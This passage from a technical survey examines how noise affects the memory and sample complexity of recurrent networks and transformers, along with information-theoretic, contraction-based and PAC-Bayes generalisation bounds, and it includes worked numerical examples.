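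In the other direction, by Theorem 3.3, every regular language has a recurrent network that recognises it without error under any noise of small enough maximum size. Such a network can keep its states well apart and return to the nearest one at each step. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) finds the same kind of margin in networks of threshold neurons, which compute exactly as long as every perturbation stays below one half. Training can also produce well-separated states. In experiments on several simple regular languages, *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) found that noise improved generalisation and helped the networks' activity form clusters that are stable under small perturbations.

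### Gaussian noise and forgetting

Gaussian noise has no maximum size. With a scale of 0.1, a perturbation exceeds one half in magnitude with probability 6 × 10⁻⁷, which is negligible in one step but not over millions. Maass and Sontag show that these rare large errors further reduce the power of recurrent networks. For each network with Gaussian noise, there is a number r such that the answer on any string longer than r symbols can depend only on the last r. Such a network can recognise strings that end with 0, but none can reliably recognise strings that begin with 0. A finite automaton can recognise strings that begin with 0 by remembering the first symbol.

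The proof uses a part of the next state's distribution that is the same for every current state. If this part has probability c, then at each step there is a probability c that the next state is drawn independently of the past, so the TV distance between the state distributions produced by two histories shrinks by at least the factor 1 − c. After r steps, the distance is at most (1 − c)^r. Once it is below 2ρ, the network cannot give different answers for the two histories.

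For one neuron with outputs between 0 and 1 and added Gaussian noise, c is at least 2Φ(−1/(2σ)), whatever the weights. With ρ = 0.25, this limits the memory to 56 symbols at σ = 0.2 and to about 1.2 million at σ = 0.1. With ten neurons and independent noise, c is the tenth power of the one-neuron value, and the limit at σ = 0.1 rises to about 10⁶² symbols, so the theorem puts no practical limit on memory in a network of ordinary width with weak noise.

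*Noisy Neural Networks and Generalizations* (Siegelmann, Roitershtein and Ben-Hur, 1999) extends the result to a much wider range of systems. "Generalizations" in the title refers to broader models, not error on new data. The paper attributes the forgetting to weak ergodicity, which means that any two starting distributions become arbitrarily close after enough input. The noise need not connect every pair of states in a single step. For example, suppose a system with three states always jumps to one of the other two with equal probability. No state can be reached in one step from all three, so there is no common part, but the TV distance between any two histories still halves at every step. The paper also proves that weakly ergodic systems are stable. If a second system's transition probabilities are close enough to the first's for every input symbol, it recognises exactly the same language,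 because small errors fade with the rest of the past instead of accumulating.

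## Noise in recurrent networks and the length of the sequence

Besides making a recurrent network forget, noise limits how fast small differences between two networks can grow. A tiny difference may double at every step without noise, but with noise the total difference after T steps is at most the sum of the differences from each step. The number of training examples a noisy network needs therefore grows much more slowly with the length of the sequence.

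### One block, T steps

Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani study recurrent networks that apply one block, a sigmoid network with w weights and q outputs, at every step. The block receives the next element of the sequence and the first q − 1 of its outputs from the previous step, which serve as its memory. The memory starts at zero. The value of the remaining output after the final step, T, is the network's answer. The number of weights stays at w regardless of the sequence's length.

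The shifted sigmoid takes values between −1/2 and 1/2, and the sign of the network's output gives the label. The noisy version adds fresh Gaussian noise of scale σ before every layer of the block at every step, and the expected-output network averages the output over this noise.

The 2023 paper's two main theorems bound the number of examples needed to come within ε of the best ramp loss in the class. Without noise, some architectures with w weights need at least a constant times wT/ε² examples (Theorem 10). For the expected-output networks, w ln(T/σ)/ε² examples are enough, up to constants and logarithms of w and 1/ε (Theorem 15). Neither theorem limits the size of the weights.

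### Errors that add up instead of multiplying

Suppose two noisy blocks, f and f̂, have output distributions within TV distance ε of each other on every input, including random inputs, and both process the same sequence. After one step, their output distributions are at most ε apart, because both memories start at zero.

At the second step the memories differ as well as the blocks. A third run, which uses f for the first step and f̂ for the second, separates the two effects. It differs from the run of f only in the second block, so those two runs end at most ε apart. It differs from the run of f̂ only in the memory, and by the data processing inequality, applying f̂ cannot increase that difference, so those two runs also end at most ε apart. The original runs are therefore at most 2ε apart. Repeating the argument gives a bound of Tε after T steps.

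Between steps, the network drops the last output and appends the next element of the sequence. Neither operation increases the distance, since dropping an output is just another function and both runs receive the same new element. The noise must be drawn anew at every step because the data processing inequality holds only for noise that is independent of the input. If the network reused a single draw, its memory would already depend on that draw.

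A cover of the single block with radius ε/T therefore gives a cover of the whole recurrent network with radius ε and no more members (Theorem 24). A final error of 0.05 requires a block radius of 0.0005 for 100 steps and 0.000005 for 10,000 steps. The cover described earlier for noisy sigmoid layers can be used for the block, and the logarithm of its size grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. Longer sequences need a finer grid for each weight, which adds a small multiple of ln T per weight to the logarithm of the cover's size.

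Because of forgetting, the sum never exceeds ε/c, however long the sequence is. Each step multiplies the old distance by the factor 1 − c from the previous section and then adds a new ε. For a memory of one neuron whose outputs span a range of 1, this limit is about 81ε at σ = 0.2. At σ = 0.1 it is 1.7 million times ε, and it is larger with several neurons, so Tε is usually the smaller bound. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani use only Tε.

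### Why sharing the block is not enough

Earlier proofs usually unfold the recurrence, treating the T steps as T layers with separate weights. The composition lemma applies to the unfolded network, but the sizes of the covers multiply. If the cover of one block has 1,000 members, the cover of the unfolded network has 1,000^T, because each step may use a different member. A recurrent network must use the same member at every step, so 1,000 are enough. At T = 100, the natural logarithm of the cover size is 691 for the unfolded network and 6.9 for the recurrent one. Unfolding a noisy network therefore brings back a bound that grows at least linearly with T.

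Without noise, however, sharing the block does not remove the linear growth. Suppose the block can double the difference between two memories at each step. An error of ε in the block can then grow to about 2^T ε after T steps, which is about 10³⁰ε after 100 steps. To compensate, the cover needs about 30 more decimal digits for each weight, and the number of extra digits is proportional to T.

Tian and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Gains from Looped Estimation under Parameter Budgets*, find the same growth for noise-free networks that apply one block repeatedly. With B parameters, T repetitions and n examples, the part of their error bound that comes from fitting the parameters is of order B(ln n + T ln B)/n. This part grows linearly with T even though repetition adds no parameters. They accept this larger error because more repetitions let a small network approximate the target more closely.

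A similar pattern appears when a model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by applying one fixed function to everything written so far. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, study how many examples it takes to learn to predict the final token. If there are N possible functions, iterating them gives at most N different results, so the required number of examples grows with ln N and does not depend on T. But for some infinite classes of VC dimension D, any learner that sees only final tokens needs at least DT/2 examples to learn reliably. Noise lets a finite list of blocks stand in for the infinite class of sigmoid blocks at every step, which gives that class the advantage of a finite one.

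### How one weight can store T labels

Theorem 10 builds on Koiran and Sontag's 1998 lower bound on the VC dimension of recurrent networks. In a simplified example, repetition can turn one real-valued weight into a long list of labels.

The labels are stored as the binary digits of the weight, so that 0.1011 stands for the labels 1, 0, 1 and 1. The network copies this number into its memory at the start. At each step it doubles the number, uses a threshold to read the digit that moves in front of the binary point, and removes that digit. The inputs are T sequences, where sequence t has a 1 in position t and 0 everywhere else, and the network outputs the digit it reads when the 1 arrives. The weight can therefore be chosen to give these T sequences any of the 2^T possible labellings. With a number of such weights proportional to w, the VC dimension is of order wT. Sigmoid neurons can approximate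 the doubling and the threshold as closely as necessary if their weights are unbounded.

A VC dimension bound concerns classification error, so Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani also have to deal with the ramp loss. An answer of 0.001 with the right sign is correct, but its ramp loss is close to 1. Their solution is to multiply the weights of the answer neuron by a large factor, which keeps the sign and moves almost every answer past the margin threshold γ. This does not disturb the rest of the computation because the answer never enters the memory. (The printed proof chooses one factor for all networks, but the factor has to depend on the network.)

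With noise at σ = 0.01, only about the first six digits of the stored number are readable, however long the sequence is. Repeated doubling amplifies the noise from the first step to a scale of 0.64 after six steps, which is most of the number's range. Copying the weight into memory again at a later step does not help, because the network can use a weight only by multiplying it by a noisy value, which blurs the same digits. Enlarging the weights of the answer neuron also fails, because it amplifies the noise along with the signal.

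### The bounds in numbers

With σ = 0.01, increasing T from 100 to 10,000 multiplies wT by 100 but ln(T/σ) by only 1.5, from 9.2 to 13.8. The table gives the values for a block with 1,000 weights. Its last column is the logarithm of the covering number for a cover of the expected outputs with radius 0.001, using the constants from the paper's proof.

| Sequence length T | wT | w ln(T/σ) | Logarithm of the covering number |
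|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 9,200 | 120,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 million | 13,800 | 134,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 billion | 18,400 | 148,000 |

The full bound grows by only about 12% for each hundredfold increase in length, even more slowly than w ln(T/σ), because most of it comes from terms that don't depend on T. These terms also make the bound larger than wT at T = 100, and the noisy network has a clear advantage only for much longer sequences. The exact length at which the advantage begins is unknown because the lower bound for noise-free networks contains an unspecified constant. The learning guarantee applies only when the number of training sequences is at least 576 times the logarithm, which is about 77 million sequences for a network with only 1,000 weights and T = 10,000.

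The bound depends on the sequence length T and the noise level σ only through their ratio, so making the noise ten times weaker loosens the bound exactly as much as making the sequences ten times longer.

### Older bounds and stable networks

Koiran and Sontag's upper bound on the VC dimension was of order w⁴T². Later bounds for real-valued recurrent networks relied on limits on the weights instead. In *Stabilizing Gradients for Deep Neural Networks via Efficient SVD Parameterization* (2018), the matrix that carries the memory from one step to the next can stretch a vector by at most a factor of 1 + r. The resulting bound on the number of examples needed grows like T⁴(1 + r)^(2T). With r = 0.01, (1 + r)^(2T) is about 7 for 100 steps but about 10⁸⁶ for 10,000 steps.

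Chen, Li and Zhao (2019), in *On Generalization Bounds of a Family of Recurrent Neural Networks*, removed the exponential growth. Their bound depends on the number of parameters and the spectral norms of the weight matrices. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani summarise it as being of order Tw‖W‖² times a factor of at most √w, where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm. The bound is still linear in T, as the lower bound for networks with unlimited weights would suggest.

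Stable networks can avoid the dependence on T. If every step multiplies differences in the memory by 0.9, an error of ε per step adds up to at most ε(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10ε at any length. *Rational Transductors* (2026) derives a length-independent bound from such a geometric series. Rácz, Petreczky and Daróczy (2024), in *Length independent generalization bounds for deep SSM architectures*, prove one for networks built from state-space models, which are recurrent models with a linear memory update. Their bound shrinks as the state-space models become more stable.

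An earlier bound for linear recurrent networks contains the norm of the input sequence, which grows like √T with the sequence length T if the elements have a constant size. *From Generalization Analysis to Optimization Designs for State Space Models* (2024) replaces this norm with the mean and variance of the data at each position, weighted by the model's remaining memory of that position. The new bound stays finite at any length if the means and variances are bounded and the memory decays exponentially.

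This kind of stability limits the size of the bound, but it also limits how long the network can retain information about an input. If an input's influence is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, it falls to 0.003% of its original size after 100 steps. The noise bound doesn't require the weights to produce this decay, but it includes a factor of ln T.

### Transformers

A transformer's VC dimension can grow slowly with sequence length, even without noise or limits on the weights. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, prove that a transformer with L layers and W parameters, reading T tokens, has a VC dimension of order at most LW ln(TW). They also construct transformers that nearly reach this bound. For a million parameters, increasing T from 100 to 10,000 raises the bound by only 25%.

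A recurrent network applies its block T times, but a transformer has L layers however long the input is. The construction by Yang and colleagues uses the same kind of storage as the binary example above. It packs a list of addresses into one real number, and each layer looks up the position given by the first address and then shifts that address out. Exact storage therefore contributes a factor of L for a transformer and a factor of T for a recurrent network. Input length matters for the transformer only because a longer input has more positions to choose from. One choice among 1,024 positions can determine ten binary labels, and doubling the number of positions adds one more label.

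The theorem covers hard attention, in which each position takes information only from the positions with the highest scores. In practice, transformers use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight. For softmax attention, Yang and colleagues know of no upper bound better than a polynomial in T.

Some tasks also require more examples as sequences get longer, whatever the size of the recurrent network. In one such task, from *When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues, 2025), each output depends on a few elements of a sequence of length N, and the input specifies which ones. A one-layer transformer with enough attention heads can learn this from a number of examples almost independent of N. Recurrent networks need at least N^c examples, for some constant c > 0, if the learner chooses the smallest weights that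 fit the data. They have to keep almost the whole sequence in memory, because a later output may depend on any part of it. If all the outputs depend on the same few elements, the number of examples recurrent networks need is also almost independent of N.

This does not contradict Theorem 15, which keeps w fixed and compares the learned network only with the best one in its class. If longer sequences require a larger memory, w has to grow with T, and the bound grows with it. If w stays fixed, the bound stays low, but even the best network in the class may perform badly.

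### Other kinds of randomness

Adding up the errors from each step also works when the randomness comes from sampling tokens instead of from Gaussian noise. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) applies the same random rule for M steps, each drawing the next binary token from probabilities that depend on the tokens so far. The aim is to learn the probability of the final token. The paper measures errors by KL divergence, which also adds up over the steps, so a one-step error of ε/M gives a final error of at most ε.

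One example is a logistic rule, a single sigmoid neuron that reads the last d tokens and outputs the probability that the next token is 1. These rules have a finite cover, and the logarithm of its size is of order d² ln d + d ln(M/ε), again with no limit on the weights. The number of steps appears only inside a logarithm, as in the bound for noisy recurrent networks.

Randomness at every step does not guarantee this for every class, though. Doron-Arad and colleagues construct classes for which learning from final tokens alone takes on the order of M/ε times as many examples as learning from complete sequences. The number of rules in these classes grows with M. Any finite class of N rules needs at most on the order of log(N)/ε examples, so the bound is lower if a small list of one-step rules is enough.

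*Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) uses noise for a different purpose, to make Mamba-2, a recurrent state-space language model, work on sequences longer than those it was trained on. For 100 extra training steps, the model's memory started from Gaussian noise instead of zero. This helped slightly in the model with 370 million parameters but not in those with 780 million and 1.3 billion. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that independent Gaussian values look little like the memory states that the larger models actually reach. The experiment does not test Theorem 15, because noise entered only at the start of each sequence and was switched off for testing. It was switched off because it made predictions for the first tokens much worse.

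### What the learner has to do

Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani report no experiments. They cite earlier work in which noise sped up the training of recurrent networks (Jim and colleagues, 1996) and made them more robust to changes in the input (Lim and colleagues, 2021), but these benefits are separate from needing fewer examples. The theorem also requires bounded activation functions, because the one-layer cover does.

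Theorem 15 assumes a learner that finds the network with the lowest ramp loss on the training set, which gradient descent is not guaranteed to do. The underlying bound on the generalisation gap still applies to whatever network gradient descent finds. Only the comparison with the best network in the class depends on the assumption.

Even measuring the training loss takes many runs, because it depends on the network's expected output, which is estimated by averaging noisy runs. With 100 runs per sequence, the standard error of that estimate can be as high as 0.05. At γ = 0.1, an error of that size can change the ramp loss by 0.5. Guaranteeing a standard error of at most 0.005 for any network takes 10,000 runs per sequence, each with T steps.

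## Loss of information from layer to layer

The capacity bounds of the previous sections hold for every network in a class, regardless of which one training produces. Other bounds depend on the training algorithm. If the trained weights carry little information about the training examples, the network cannot have fitted many of the examples' chance features, so its average generalisation gap must be small. Noise inside a network removes information at every layer, which suggests that deep noisy networks should generalise well. However, the guaranteed loss of information per layer is tiny unless the noise is large or the layers are very narrow.

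### Information about the training sample

Mutual information measures how much one random quantity reveals about another. It is the KL divergence between their joint distribution and the distribution they would have if they were independent. If S is a fair coin flip, I(S;W) is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), when W is an exact copy of S, and zero when W is independent of S.

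Now let S be the training sample, with m examples, and W the trained weights. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, prove that for a loss between 0 and 1

|E[R(W) − R̂(W)]| ≤ √(I(S;W)/(2m)),

where E averages over training samples and over any randomness in training. The general theorem also allows unbounded losses, provided that their tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's.

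The proof compares the average training loss of weights trained on S with the average loss on S of weights trained on a separate sample. The separately trained weights are independent of S, so their loss on S is an honest estimate of their loss on new data. The difference Δ between the two averages is therefore the average gap. A standard inequality for the KL divergence gives, for every number λ,

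λΔ − λ²/(8m) ≤ I(S;W).

Choosing λ = 4mΔ turns this into 2mΔ² ≤ I(S;W), which is the bound.

An algorithm that chooses among a million functions has a mutual information of at most ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. With 10,000 examples, the average gap is then at most 0.026, compared with 0.031 from the counting argument in the first section for the same class. If the algorithm returns nearly the same function for most samples, the mutual information can be far below 13.8 nats, which lowers this bound but not the counting bound.

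This bound holds only on average, whereas the counting bound held with 99% confidence. Xu and Raginsky also prove a high-probability version, which divides the mutual information by the permitted probability of failure. To keep the gap below 0.1 with 99% confidence for the million functions, this version requires about 277,000 examples if the mutual information is the full 13.8 nats, compared with about 960 for the counting bound.

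If the weights are real-valued and training is deterministic, I(S;W) can be infinite, as Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026) note in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, because the digits of a single real number can encode a whole sample. Adding Gaussian noise to the weight updates makes the information easier to control, but it also changes the training algorithm and may make it perform worse, according to *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (2026).

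*Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (2019) avoids the problem in many cases by measuring the information between W and each example Z_i separately. Its bound is the average of √(I(Z_i;W)/2) over the examples. If W is the average of m numbers drawn from a normal distribution, I(S;W) is infinite, but I(Z_i;W) is only ½ ln(m/(m − 1)) nats, or about 1/(2m). With 10,000 numbers, the bound on the generalization gap is 0.005.

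### A bound for every layer

*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, by He, Yu and Goldfeld, extends the per-example bound to a network's internal layers. Given the weights, a layer's output has one distribution when the input is a training example and another when the input is new. The KL divergence between the two, with the labels included, measures how easily one can tell from the output that the network trained on that input. At the last layer, the average gap is at most the average of √(KL/2). At an earlier layer, the bound must also include the information that the later weights carry about that layer's output.

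By the ordinary data processing inequality, these bounds never increase from the input to the output. At the input, the bound is the per-example bound above. This holds even without noise, but the bounds may then not improve, because a layer that maps different inputs to different outputs loses no information. The result compares layers within one network, so it does not show that a deeper network has a smaller generalisation gap than a shallow one.

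The paper analyses a linear network with a tanh at the output that separates two Gaussian clouds of points. With ten dimensions, 100 examples and a loss between 0 and 4, its formula gives a bound of 0.634 at the input and 0.633 at the output. The formula understates the effect of the last layer because its derivation counts the estimation error in all ten directions, although that layer passes on only one. Counting only that direction would lower the output bound to about 0.2 when the clouds are well separated.

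A second bound uses the Wasserstein distance, which later layers can increase. The bound therefore contains the Lipschitz constants of the remaining layers, and any layer may give its lowest value. In a ten-layer example, the third, fifth or seventh layer gave the lowest value, depending on how the algorithm scaled the weights.

### How much one noisy layer removes

A strong data processing inequality says how much information a layer must lose. It has the form

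divergence after the layer ≤ η × divergence before it,

where the contraction coefficient η is the largest ratio that any two input distributions can produce. Without noise, a layer that does anything useful has η = 1.

For TV distance, the worst case is always a pair of fixed inputs. If the layer's outputs before noise lie in a set of diameter D, then

η ≤ 2Φ(D/(2σ)) − 1,

which is the TV distance between two Gaussians whose centres are D apart. This is also the factor 1 − c by which a noisy recurrent network forgets its past at each step. The bounds above use KL divergence, but Polyanskiy and Wu (2014), in *Dissipation of information in channels with input constraints*, recall that the coefficient for KL divergence is never larger than the one for TV distance, and usually smaller.

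For d sigmoid neurons, D is √d. The table gives the factor for a single layer.

| Neurons in the layer | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9999994 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 1 − 3 × 10⁻⁵⁶ | 0.998 | 0.25 |
| 250 | 1 − 10⁻¹³⁵⁹ | 1 − 3 × 10⁻⁵⁶ | 0.89 |

For a layer of 250 neurons, even a factor of 0.9 requires a noise scale of 4.8, almost five times the range of a neuron's output.

Using the smaller coefficient for KL divergence would not change this. A Gaussian layer whose outputs can be D apart has a KL coefficient of at least 1 − e^(−D²/(8σ²)), by a general lower bound that He and colleagues use in their analysis of Dropout. For one neuron at σ = 0.1, the bound is 0.999996.

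The covering-number bounds work with far weaker noise because the noise only has to hide small differences. A contraction coefficient depends on the two outputs that are farthest apart, such as 0 and 1, and weak noise hardly obscures a difference that large.

He and colleagues use the TV coefficient with D = √(2d) times the largest absolute output. For sigmoid neurons, this D is valid but larger than necessary, so one neuron at σ = 0.5 gets a factor of 0.84 instead of 0.68. For tanh neurons, D is too small, because the proof bounds (a − b)² by a² + b², which fails when a and b have opposite signs. Outputs of −1 and 1 are 2 apart, but the formula gives D = 1.41 for one neuron, so the factor at σ = 0.5 should be 0.95 instead of 0.84. The theorem holds for tanh with D = 2√d.

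Activations must be bounded, because Polyanskiy and Wu show that if only the average size of a signal is limited, a rare large pulse can pass through the noise almost intact. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 in 96% of cases and otherwise outputs +5 for one class of inputs and −5 for the other. The mean square of the signal is only 1, yet noise of scale 1 removes less than a millionth of the TV distance between the classes. Over L noisy steps, the information can fall as slowly as (ln ln L)/ln L if only the average is limited, but it falls exponentially if the signal itself is bounded.

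### Dropout and DropConnect

Dropout, which switches off each neuron with probability δ, also causes contraction. For a layer of d neurons, He and colleagues prove that the KL coefficient is exactly

η = 1 − δ^d.

In the worst case, every neuron carries the same message, and the message is lost only if Dropout switches off all of them. At δ = 0.5, the coefficient is 0.5 for one neuron, 0.999 for ten and within 10⁻⁷⁵ of one for 250. DropConnect switches off individual connections instead of neurons. Its coefficient is at most one minus the probability that every connection between two layers is off at once. For two layers of ten neurons at δ = 0.5, that probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

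Gaussian noise needs a scale of 0.74 to match the effect of 50% Dropout on one sigmoid neuron. Unlike Gaussian noise, Dropout has a coefficient that does not depend on the size of the outputs, so it also works for ReLU neurons, and amplifying the signal does not weaken its effect. Gaussian noise has the advantage for covering numbers, because it makes nearby values look alike and Dropout does not.

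He and colleagues describe the decay with depth as approximately exponential. This is true for layers of equal width, but the decay can be extremely slow. With ten neurons per layer and 50% Dropout, the product of the coefficients takes about 710 layers to halve.

### The complete bound

Each noisy layer contributes its coefficient, and for a loss between 0 and 1 the bound on the average gap becomes the average over the examples of

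√( ½ [ η₁η₂⋯η_L · I(X_i;W | Y_i) + I(Y_i;W) ] ),

where X_i is a training input and Y_i its label. The label has a separate term because it does not pass through the network.

The label term is at most ln K for K labels. With ten labels, this value alone would contribute 1.07 to the bound, making it vacuous. But ln K greatly overestimates the term if the order of the training examples doesn't affect training. The weights can then provide little more information about one label than how often each label occurs in the sample, which is about (K − 1)/(2m) nats. For 10,000 examples, this contributes only 0.015 to the bound.

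The input term is harder to control. If the weights store real-valued training inputs exactly, it is infinite and remains infinite after being multiplied by 0.68. After the first noisy layer, however, the divergence is finite and at most D²/(2σ²), the KL divergence between the two Gaussians that are farthest apart. This limit grows like 1/σ², and for 250 neurons at σ = 0.1 it is 12,500 nats. It does not depend on the number of examples, so on its own it cannot show that more data reduces the generalisation gap.

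For a numerical example, He and colleagues assume that each weight can take only B values, so the information is at most the number of weights times ln B. They start with a network that has 10 inputs, 30 hidden neurons and 2 outputs, and split the hidden layer into two layers with 30 neurons in total. The bound is lowest when one of the new layers has a single neuron. They warn that this optimum comes from their worst-case estimate of the information. The weight counts support this, since splitting the 30 neurons into layers of 1 and then 29 reduces the number of weights from 360 to 97, which lowers the estimate.

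The paper applies the whole estimate to every example, so its plotted bounds do not shrink as the sample grows. If the examples are independent, the information about each one sums to at most the total, so the estimate can be divided by the number of examples, m. With two possible values per weight and 10,000 examples, the bound without noise is 0.112 for the original network and 0.058 for the split one. With noise of scale 0.5 and the label term left out, the bounds are 0.103 and 0.044, so most of the improvement comes from the split network having fewer weights.

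The information is also easy to bound for the Gibbs algorithm, which draws the weights at random and favours those with a low training loss. The probability of each choice is proportional to a fixed starting probability times e^(−α × training loss). The average gap is then at most

(α/(4m)) √(γη₁η₂⋯η_L + 1 − γ),

where γ is an unknown number between 0 and 1. With α = 1,000 and 10,000 examples, this is at most 0.025 even without any contraction. For this algorithm, He and colleagues conclude that deeper and narrower networks generalise better. Strictly, their result lowers only the upper bound, and a narrower network may also have a higher training loss.

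Strong contraction also harms the predictions, because the noise weakens useful signal as well as memorised details. In a problem with two equally common classes, a single run of the network errs with probability at least (1 − η₁η₂⋯η_L)/2, where the η's are the coefficients for TV distance. Halving the input term's contribution to the bound requires η₁η₂⋯η_L = 0.25, and then at least 37.5% of single runs are wrong. Averaging the outputs of many runs can recover a weak signal, but the theorem covers the average loss of single runs, not the loss of the averaged output.

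### Terms that are hard to measure

All these bounds concern the average gap for one training algorithm and one data distribution. Unlike a high-probability bound for the whole class, they give no guarantee for the particular network that training produced. However, they can reflect what an algorithm does on realistic data instead of what the worst network in the class could do. This requires estimating how strongly millions of weights depend on each training example when the data distribution is unknown. Even a rough estimate would require training the network many times on fresh samples. Bouyahia and colleagues call such terms analytically intractable for realistic data, because the training process defines the relevant distributions only implicitly.

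They calculate every term for one simple problem, estimating the mean of a Gaussian from noisy copies of the data. They add noise of standard deviation t to the training inputs only. Their bound on the generalisation gap is the sum of three terms: the mismatch between noisy training data and clean test data, the information about individual examples, and the information about individual noise draws.

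For one-dimensional data with standard deviation 1, a loss between 0 and 1, and 1,000 examples with ten noisy copies each, the bound without noise is 0.016, all of it from the information about examples. At t = 0.1, the mismatch adds 0.004 and the information about noise draws adds 0.113, far more than any reduction in the original 0.016 could offset. The total bound also rises with the noise in Bouyahia and colleagues' plots for this problem, although they argue that moderate noise gives the best balance.

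The third term is large partly because all examples share the same ten noise draws, which therefore do not average out over the sample. Noise injection usually uses a new draw for each example, which would greatly reduce this term. The mismatch, which contributes 0.22 at t = 1, would remain unless the test inputs received the same noise as the training inputs.

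## Noise in the weights: PAC-Bayes and compression bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds avoid the terms that make information-theoretic bounds hard to compute. They compare the trained weights with a distribution chosen before seeing the data. This comparison gives a finite number only if the weights are random, so PAC-Bayes analyses add noise to the weights instead of to the neurons' outputs. The usual formula contains 1/σ², where σ² is the noise variance, so the bound becomes vacuous when the noise is weak.

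### From noisy weights to noisy neurons

If a neuron has weights w and inputs x, adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each weight adds Gaussian noise with variance σ² Σ x_i² to the sum w·x. *Flipout* (2018) gives the same formula. The noise on the sum therefore has standard deviation σ‖x‖. With 250 inputs of 0.5 each, ‖x‖ is about 7.9, so a standard deviation of 0.01 on each weight becomes about 0.079 on the sum.

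The network also uses the same draw of the weights for multiple examples. The resulting noise is perfectly correlated for inputs that point in the same direction and independent for perpendicular inputs. In a fully connected network, one can instead draw separate noise of scale σ‖x‖ for each example and each neuron. *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (2015) introduced this replacement to make training gradients less random. It leaves the average loss unchanged because the distribution of outputs for each individual example stays the same.

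The effect of weight noise grows with the signal, so a network cannot drown it out by amplifying the signal between layers. In the earlier two-weight network with output w₂w₁x, noise on both weights gives the output a variance of σ²x²(w₁² + w₂² + σ²). Multiplying w₁ by ten and dividing w₂ by ten cut the noise penalty to a hundredth in the earlier example. With noise on both weights, the same rescaling makes the variance about 50 times larger if both weights start at 1 and σ is 0.1.

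### The bound and its Gaussian cost

Let P be a distribution over weights that the analyst fixes in advance, called the prior, and let Q be the distribution of the noisy trained weights, called the posterior. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, use a version of the PAC-Bayes theorem that implies

E_Q[R(w)] ≤ E_Q[R̂(w)] + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)) / (2(m − 1)) ).

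With probability 1 − δ over the training sample, this bound holds for every Q at once, including one that depends on the sample. The left side is the average error of single noisy draws on new data. If P gives equal probability to a million functions and Q puts all its probability on one of them, the KL divergence is ln 1,000,000. With 10,000 examples and 99% confidence, the bound on the gap is 0.037, close to the 0.031 from simple counting.

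For a network, take Q to be a Gaussian of scale σ centred on the trained weights w, and P a Gaussian of the same scale centred on some fixed point w₀. The KL divergence between them is

‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²).

Noise added between layers cannot replace weight noise in a PAC-Bayes bound with a Gaussian prior, because it leaves the weights fixed, and the KL divergence between a point mass and a Gaussian is infinite.

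Suppose training ends at a distance of 10 from w₀, with 60,000 examples and 95% confidence. At σ = 0.1, the KL divergence is 100/0.02 = 5,000 and the complexity term, the square root in the bound, is 0.20. At σ = 0.01, the divergence is 500,000 and the term is 2.0, which makes the bound vacuous. Reducing the term to 0.20 at σ = 0.01 would take 6 million examples.

The theorem also has a sharper form, which bounds the KL divergence between the training and test error rates instead of their difference. If the noisy network makes no training errors, this form gives an upper bound on its test error of 8% at σ = 0.1 and 99.98% at σ = 0.01.

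### Why σ enters as a power

The formula measures the distance from w₀ in units of the noise scale σ. Under a Gaussian prior with standard deviation σ, the density at a point k standard deviations from the centre is e^(−k²/2) times the density at the centre. If the distance stays fixed, reducing σ tenfold makes k ten times larger and the penalty, k²/2, a hundred times larger.

A wider prior avoids some of this cost. Suppose the network has d weights and write D for ‖w − w₀‖. If P has the best possible width, the general formula for Gaussians gives

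KL = (d/2) ln(1 + D²/(dσ²)),

which grows only logarithmically as σ approaches zero. The best width depends on the trained weights, but the analyst can choose from a list of widths fixed in advance at a small extra cost. With D = 10 and a million weights, the two priors compare as follows:

| Noise scale σ | KL, prior of width σ | KL, best width |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 4,975 |
| 0.01 | 500,000 | 347,000 |
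| 0.001 | 50 million | 2.3 million |
| 0.0001 | 5 billion | 4.6 million |

The two columns differ noticeably once σ falls below D/√d, the typical distance that a single weight moved, which is 0.01 here. The bound is already vacuous at that point, because with 60,000 examples it is informative only when the KL divergence is below about 120,000. Wherever the bound is informative, the logarithm is nearly linear, so the KL divergence is close to D²/(2σ²) with either prior.

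The covering-number bound for noisy sigmoid networks depends on σ only through ln(1/σ), and its complexity term includes several units for every weight even when the noise is strong. The PAC-Bayes complexity term can fall far below one unit per weight if the network works without precise weights.

### Flat minima and the first non-vacuous bounds

Stronger noise lowers the KL term but usually raises the training error of the noisy network. The Taylor expansion used earlier for layer noise shows that weight noise raises the average loss by about (σ²/2) tr H, where H now contains second derivatives with respect to the weights. A minimum with a small trace is called flat, and the same noise raises the loss less there.

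For a loss between 0 and 1, with D = 10 and 60,000 examples as before, if tr H is 10, the best noise scale is 0.13, and the rise in training loss and the complexity term add up to 0.24. If tr H is 1,000, the best scale is 0.027 and the total is 1.12. The second total exceeds the maximum loss, so only the flatter network gets a useful guarantee, even though both could fit the training data equally well without noise.

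Langford and Caruana applied this idea in 2001 to networks with two hidden neurons, by testing how far each weight could move before the training error rose. That test fails in large networks, where a single weight often has a negligible effect. Dziugaite and Roy instead used gradient descent to minimise the bound, adjusting the centre of Q and a separate noise variance for each weight. They centred the prior on the random weights from which training started. The initial weights of their smallest single-layer network have a norm of about 24, so with a prior centred on zero, the bound would have included a penalty for that distance even if training had not changed the weights.

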